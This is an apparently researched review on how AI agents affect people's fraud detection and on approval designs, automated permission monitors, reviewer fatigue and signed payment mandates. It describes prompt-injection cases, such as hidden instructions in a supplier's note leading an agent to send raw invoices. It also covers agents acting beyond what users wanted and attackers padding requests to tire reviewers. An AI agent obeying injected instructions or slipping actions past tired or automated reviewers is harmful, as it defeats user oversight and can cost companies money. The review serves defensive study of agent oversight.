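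Studies of phishing have mostly tested whether help works while people have it. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), 34 people classified emails alone and then classified new ones with a language model's help. The study ended with a questionnaire rather than a second unaided test, so it could not show whether their unaided detection had improved or worsened. *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty* (2025), a survey experiment with 489 people, found that advice about the particular email worked better than generic advice, and that inaccurate advice could make people less accurate. Both studies measured detection, and a few unaided emails could easily be added at the end of such an experiment, although they would reveal only short-term effects.

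### Giving up sooner

A clerk who can still recognise a suspicious request may not make the effort to check it. Inoteq's employee, for example, was suspicious enough to phone the supplier but did not call back when the line was bad. If using AI makes people less persistent, they might leave more checks unfinished.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested persistence in randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first experiment, participants solved 12 fraction problems with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants who had used the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

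The first experiment probably exaggerated the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone who was bad at fractions could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. The second experiment used an unaided test at the start instead, and the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%). The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

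Results in the second experiment varied with how people said they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | Share of the group with AI | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| No assistant available | – | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the assistant, so these results do not establish that asking for answers does harm and asking for hints does not. Those who ignored the assistant did better than those who never had one. Ignoring an assistant is unlikely to improve anyone's arithmetic, so this group probably contained more able or more motivated people. The people who asked for answers may likewise have been less motivated from the start, although the groups did not differ significantly on the opening test.

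These experiments measured problem-solving and effort, and involved no deception. People had used the assistant for only 10 to 15 minutes and could skip problems without penalty. Some may simply have been annoyed to lose it. Liu and colleagues also note that most earlier evidence of lost skills was correlational or came from small samples. These results are therefore weak evidence that a year of using agents makes people careless about fraud.

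### The proposed "AI Guard-Down Effect"

Abouzahra offers a theory of how AI could make people less wary of fraud. An agent interprets messages for its user, for example by telling a clerk that a supplier has moved to a new bank. The clerk treats this interpretation as a sign that the message is safe, leaves the checking to the agent (which Abouzahra calls "verification displacement") and comes to see less of a threat.

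Abouzahra proposes experiments on sorting messages, sharing sensitive data and adopting AI tools that an employer has not approved, but reports no results.

The theory also fits a loss of detection limited to messages the agent handles better than a general loss. If the agent's interpretation reassures the clerk, that reassurance should be absent when no agent has interpreted the message, and the clerk might even be more careful. The loss would spread to other messages only if the clerk began to see messages in general as less threatening or lost the habit of checking them. The planned experiments could distinguish these possibilities if they included messages that people receive without AI help.

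### Could AI teach people what to look for?

AI help could also make people better at spotting fraud. An agent that points out a changed letter in a supplier's address might teach clerks to look for such changes elsewhere, and it could give them some of the feedback they normally lack. Clerks would not learn this from an agent that silently removes suspicious emails, because they would never see what it caught.

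Some evidence suggests that people learn from working with AI, but it is no stronger than the evidence that they lose skills. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team suggests that the Japanese doctors who improved may have carried over skills from working with the software. The reply also cites a retrospective study by Orzeszko and others, which reports that trainees who had the software early in training did better in later colonoscopies. In the Norwegian trial, though, less experienced doctors found polyps in more patients with the software, but the gain disappeared when they lost it.

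The way an AI helps may affect how well people do without it. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Bastani and others in which help from GPT-4 during maths practice left school pupils worse at working alone, while a version designed as a tutor did less harm. In the news experiment, people whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes alone afterwards, though slightly worse during the conversation. That correlation could easily be chance, because it was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047) and Rani and colleagues examined 21 conversational strategies.

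### From an agent's prompts to a stranger's call

Agents would make people easier to manipulate in general only if approving an agent's requests makes people check less, and they continue to check less when the agent is absent. Anthropic's test with planted commands gives some support for the first condition within a single session. Researchers have tested the second only with other kinds of AI, such as colonoscopy software and the news chatbot, and the results conflict.

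For detection to weaken when the AI is absent, the loss must also spread to different kinds of requests, such as a phone call from a stranger. The closest evidence comes from the experiments on computer notifications, which did not involve AI agents and found that habituation carried over mainly to similar-looking messages. Nobody seems to have tested whether months of working with an agent make people more likely to fall for a scam when they aren't using one.

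## Which agent designs help people catch the bad request?

Companies can change how agents ask for approval without knowing whether people's carelessness with agents spreads to other things they do. The simplest change is to ask less often. This should help people who are tired of prompts, and it can make bad requests a larger share of the requests they see. It doesn't help someone who can't tell from a prompt what the action would do.

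### Asking less often

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to show how more human review could make an agent less safe. A program scores each proposed action for risk, lets those below a threshold go ahead, and passes the rest to a person (this is called escalation). The chance that the person stops a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of requests they have already reviewed:

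r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20% at 65 requests, where it stays.

Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, after labelling 83 of them as needing approval or too dangerous to run. With a capacity of 25, the best threshold escalated 64% of the actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When the program escalated everything, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, because harmless requests had used up the reviewer's good attention before many of them arrived.

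Nobody has fitted this fatigue curve to data from real people. Turan assumed it and acknowledges that the main result follows from the assumption. The formula leaves out recovery during breaks and assumes that a fresh reviewer never misses anything. But Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so keeping reviewers fresh would not be enough. In Yan's experiment, cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not help people stop more bad actions.

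The model is more useful as a warning about attackers. In another simulation, Turan placed 50 harmless actions before a malicious one. The malicious action got past the reviewer 40% of the time when the program escalated 88% of routine actions. When it escalated 26%, the attack always failed unless at least about 100 harmless actions came first. A company that escalates nearly everything may therefore make it easy for an attacker to tire out its reviewers.

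Someone still has to decide which requests don't need a person's review. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which software blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The sorting depends on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. In the clerk's case, a matched invoice payable to an account the company has used for years might go ahead, while a change of bank details would always stop.

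Users seem reluctant to write such rules for themselves. The 35 people in Yan's experiment who set standing rules chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They spent an average of 129 seconds on rules and prompts, compared with 142 seconds for people who approved every action, but that difference could be due to chance. An employer could write the rules once for everyone, and would have more reason to think about rare frauds than someone who wants to finish a task.

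Software could also learn what each user tends to allow. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share, then trained a model to predict their answers. It was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time on the cases it was confident about. But the model predicts what a person would approve, which is not always safe. If the clerk approves changes of bank details by reflex, a model trained on the clerk's choices will learn to approve them too.

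The possible saving also depends on the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Buyers who compare agents only by accuracy would miss this difference.

### Letting a second program decide

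Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code uses a program to answer most permission prompts. Anthropic says that actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead unchecked. Riskier actions go through a fast first check that errs towards blocking, and a slower second check uses reasoning to review whatever the first one flagged. Both checks use the user's instructions and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't affect the result. After a block, the agent usually tries a safer approach. It asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

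In early tests, the two checks together blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic staff sessions. They missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The first check alone missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones, about 20 times as many as the full system. Anthropic chose to miss more bad actions in return for far fewer interruptions.

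The safety company Apollo Research has since supplied artificial attacks to test the system. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after it strengthened the checks. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to plant instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This result is weak evidence about the checks themselves, however, because such attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models with no extra safeguards.

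Auto mode also did better in the flagged sessions from real use, where serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of sessions, compared with 6.3% under manual approval. But users had chosen their own mode, and the sample included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Flagging could also have lowered the auto mode figure if the safety systems flagged many sessions for attempts that the checks had already blocked, since those sessions would contain little actual harm.

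All of these results come from Anthropic itself, which grants that someone who really does read every prompt might lose protection by switching.

Cursor, another coding tool, has a similar feature. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that the feature blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. These figures indicate how convenient the feature is, but readers can't judge its safety because the paper gives no figure for the dangerous actions it misses.

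An automated check could also help the people who still review requests, by making bad ones a larger share of what they see. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, and a check with the error rates from Anthropic's early tests sent everything it blocked to a person, that person would see about 400 harmless actions and 83 dangerous ones out of every 100,000 actions checked. About one request in six would be dangerous, which should greatly weaken the low-prevalence effect. But the other 17 dangerous actions would go ahead unseen, and the reviewer would get far less practice with ordinary work.

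These checks were designed for coding, so their error rates don't show how well a similar program would spot a forged invoice. An accounts department would have to test such a program with its own set of forged invoices.

### Approving a plan

An agent can ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding agent Devin presents a plan first and asks for a separate review of the finished code. ACE, an academic system, replaces step-by-step prompts with one decision about an abstract plan. Approving plans should reduce habituation, because plans are rare and differ from one another. People can also compare a plan with what they wanted. Claude Code's users reject far more plans than commands, but this does not show that they catch more dangerous steps.

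Plan approval has a serious weakness in the clerk's case. On Monday the clerk might approve a plan to process the week's supplier emails and pay whatever is due on Friday. The forged email arrives on Wednesday, and changing the bank details fits the plan. A plan protects the company only if it lists what the agent may not do and software stops the agent from going beyond the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers treat a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, so people may look less closely after approving a plan.

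*When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes the usual practice as letting the agent run a task from start to finish and then having the user inspect the result. That works for a draft report, which the user can correct, but the agent may already have sent a payment by the time the user checks it.

The way an agent presents a plan also affects whether people find its mistakes. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewed plans and drafts, some containing errors, for writing tasks. They overlooked errors least often when the interface drew attention to the plan's assumptions and most often when it asked "what if" questions. No other difference between the versions was statistically significant. Prompting people to think more therefore doesn't necessarily help them find errors, and designers need to test the specific prompts they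 use.

### Showing what an action would do

Some approval prompts leave out the fact that makes the action wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so even an attentive user could accept the request.

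The study tested four versions of the prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's rules.

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The user's original rule and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
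| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

If we pool each group's decisions, d′, which measures how well people tell good requests from bad ones, rises from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the last version. The criterion falls from about 0.75 to 0.2, meaning that people also became readier to refuse. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Rearranging the facts may have helped further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points was compatible with no effect.

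The last version quoted the user's rule and named the exact file and recipient. It then stated what the action would do, given the earlier steps, and linked to the supporting records. A version for the clerk might say that the change would send all future payments for a packaging supplier to an account the company has never used, and that the instruction came from an email address that isn't on file. The clerk could then see the source of the request as well as the agent's summary.

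This design supplies missing information, which reducing the number of prompts would not do. It may work less well in an office, where far fewer than half of the requests are bad. It also doubles the time per decision. At 80 requests a day, the extra 17 seconds per decision would add about 23 minutes to the clerk's work, so a company might use the full version only for the few actions that can do serious damage. A confident but wrong statement could also mislead people who would otherwise have checked the records, and the researchers say they still need to test this.

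### Changing the prompt and slowing people down

Varying a prompt's appearance is meant to reduce habituation. In the app-store experiment, people whose warnings kept changing refused more of the risky apps after three weeks, but nobody seems to have run a comparable test with agents. A simpler option is to give dangerous actions a prompt design that never appears for harmless ones. This would make prompts somewhat less consistent, and the design would become familiar if the agent used it every few minutes.

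A forced pause discourages quick, automatic approval. Some designs make people wait, while others make them reason about a problem before they see the AI's advice. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) reports that this reasoning can make people less likely to follow wrong advice, though it often makes the system harder to use. Before showing the agent's recommendation, an approval form could ask the clerk how the supplier last confirmed its bank details.

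A pause can also be too long. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes earlier work in which people skimmed when there was too little friction and felt burdened when there was too much. A ten-second wait on each of 80 requests would add 13 minutes to the clerk's day, compared with ten seconds if it applied only to one change of bank details. With so many waits, the clerk might just get into the habit of looking at their phone. Waiting also gives the clerk no new evidence, so it helps only if something on the screen or in the files could reveal the fraud.

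### Breaks and rotation

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and rotating reviewers between tasks. European rules already limit airport security screeners to 20 minutes of inspecting X-ray images at a time, after which they must rest or do another job.

Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, tested whether the limit on session length is necessary. In a laboratory, 71 professional screeners inspected images for an hour, some with a ten-minute break every 20 minutes and others with no break. Breaks made no difference to how well they detected weapons, although screeners without breaks reported more distress. In a four-month airport trial, 22 screeners could work for up to an hour at a time. Their detection of planted threats declined during a session only when they were inspecting many images a minute.

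*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* similarly found no significant drop in vigilance as experts read up to 200 mammogram cases in a row. They became faster and recalled fewer healthy women for further tests.

These professionals chose to look for rare targets and did little else during a session, so they may cope better than someone who answers prompts in the middle of other work. Even so, the results suggest that a company should worry more about how fast requests arrive than about how long the clerk has been at the desk. Rotation also has a drawback that barely arises at airports, where screeners don't need to know a bag's history. A clerk who takes over midweek hasn't followed the correspondence with suppliers.

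### Planting test requests

Airports also use software to insert fictional weapons into about 1–4% of the X-ray images of real bags. The software tells screeners afterwards whether they found the weapon. This makes targets less rare and lets the airport measure how many the screeners catch. Under EU rules, screeners who find too few must retrain and pass a test before they return to the job, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

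Buser analysed four years of records from one airport, with about 1.2 million planted images and 1,194 tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners who found more of the planted images were also more likely to find the real items. This shows that planted images can measure skill, but not whether they improve it, because Buser did not compare the airport with one that planted none.

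One or two tests per person reveal very little. Buser estimated that an airport needs about 100 planted images per screener to compare screeners even roughly, and more before a score should have consequences. A clerk who handles 80 requests a day, 1% of them planted, would need about six months to see 100 planted requests. A company could get a usable figure for a whole department much sooner, and would have less reason to single anyone out.

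Test requests also have to look real. When Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images, 34% of the images appeared to contain a visible flaw or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may learn to spot the flaws instead of the weapons. A company that always misspelled the supplier's name in its test requests would teach clerks to look for misspellings, and they could still miss a forged request with the correct spelling.

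For a payments office, test requests seem to be the best available way to deal with the rarity of bad requests and the lack of feedback. The software would have to stop any money from leaving and reveal the test as soon as the clerk began a check, so that nobody phoned a real supplier about an imaginary account. The main drawback may be resentment. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers could reuse the data to judge performance, and that people may start working to score well on the measure. They suggest responding to a missed test with a break, a change of task or retraining. So far, researchers have planted bad requests to measure how well people supervise agents, but nobody seems to have tested whether doing so for months improves people's supervision.

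### The limits of training

Training can help people who don't know what a fraud looks like, but not all training works. Many companies send staff simulated phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. The lesson did not improve later detection in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a long study at a large company in which half of the participants saw it after clicking. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more of the simulated emails, compared with 647 in the other half.

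A specialist company had designed the lesson to accepted guidelines, so poor material is not an obvious explanation. People could skip the lesson, and some may have misunderstood what it meant. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a later study of the same kind of training, found that it could leave employees with misunderstandings and too much confidence. Employees who think the company is catching dangerous emails for them have less reason to be careful.

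Teaching people to spot warning signs won't help when a forgery has none, and it doesn't give a busy clerk more time to make a phone call. However, neither study shows that all training is useless.

### Limiting the damage

Other designs still work when nobody notices anything wrong. A company could cap its agent's total payments to any new account at $2,000 until someone confirms the account by phone. A forged change of bank details could then cost $2,000 instead of $50,000. If an attempt costs a criminal $500 to prepare and the clerk's checks stop 90% of attempts, the criminal would receive an average of $200 per attempt and lose money. Without any checks, the criminal would receive $2,000 and still profit, though the limit would reduce the company's loss.

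The limit mainly affects genuine suppliers, who must wait for larger payments when they change banks. The company should also enforce the limit in the payment system or at the bank, where the check only has to compare the payment with a fixed sum. Software that interprets an agent's actions can misclassify them. Yan simulated rules that forbade whole categories of action, using a language model to decide which tools belonged to each category. The rules failed to block 14% of the tools they should have blocked, and blocked 4% of those they should have allowed.

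Making actions reversible protects people who approve something by mistake. Claude Code lets an agent edit files inside a project without a check, partly because programmers keep earlier versions and can restore them. An accounts system could similarly keep using the old bank details until the next day and let the clerk withdraw the change before then. This delays the change by a day and works only if someone discovers the error in time.

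### Proving who sent the agent

Verified identity could replace lost warning signs, such as the hour or wording of a request. If genuine agents carried a digital signature showing who ran them and for whom, a business could be suspicious of any agent without one. Very few agents offer this today, as Arkose's figures showed. Agent suppliers would have to agree on a standard and protect the secret keys used to sign, and businesses would have to decide how to treat honest agents that had no signature.

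Signed payment instructions go further by recording what the user authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed digital permissions called mandates. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) explains that each mandate covers a narrow set of actions and has an expiry time. The following example, based on the descriptions in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) and *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), shows how a company could use AP2 when it wants an agent to buy packaging.

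1. The clerk tells the shopping agent to buy 5,000 boxes for no more than $2,000, and signs that instruction.
2. The agent finds a seller. The seller signs a checkout that lists the exact goods and price, say $1,800.
3. Software calculates a short digital fingerprint of the checkout and puts it into two new mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment.
4. The clerk approves and signs these mandates. If the clerk authorised the purchase in advance, the agent can complete this step alone, but only when the offer meets the original conditions exactly.
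5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the service that holds the company's payment details. The service verifies it and returns a payment token, which stands in for those details.
6. The agent gives the seller the purchase mandate and the token. The seller confirms that the checkout is the one it signed and starts the payment.

If someone changed the price to $8,100 after step 3, the fingerprint would no longer match, and the payment would fail even if the clerk didn't notice the new price. The signatures also leave a record of who authorised what, which could help settle a dispute like the one between Mobius and Inoteq.

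*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) points out that AP2 checks whether a mandate is cryptographically correct but cannot guarantee that the agents built it from trustworthy information. If the clerk believes a dishonest seller and signs, the protocol will carry out the purchase as designed. There is also little evidence yet about how people use AP2. A clerk who has to sign 60 mandates a day could start signing them as automatically as they once clicked "approve".

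AP2 handles purchases, so the forged email about the packaging supplier would need a related safeguard. The supplier could sign any change of bank details with a key the company verified when they began doing business. A criminal who had only broken into the supplier's mailbox could not produce that signature, and the accounts system could reject the change before it reached the clerk. The company would then have to protect the stored key as carefully as the phone number on file.
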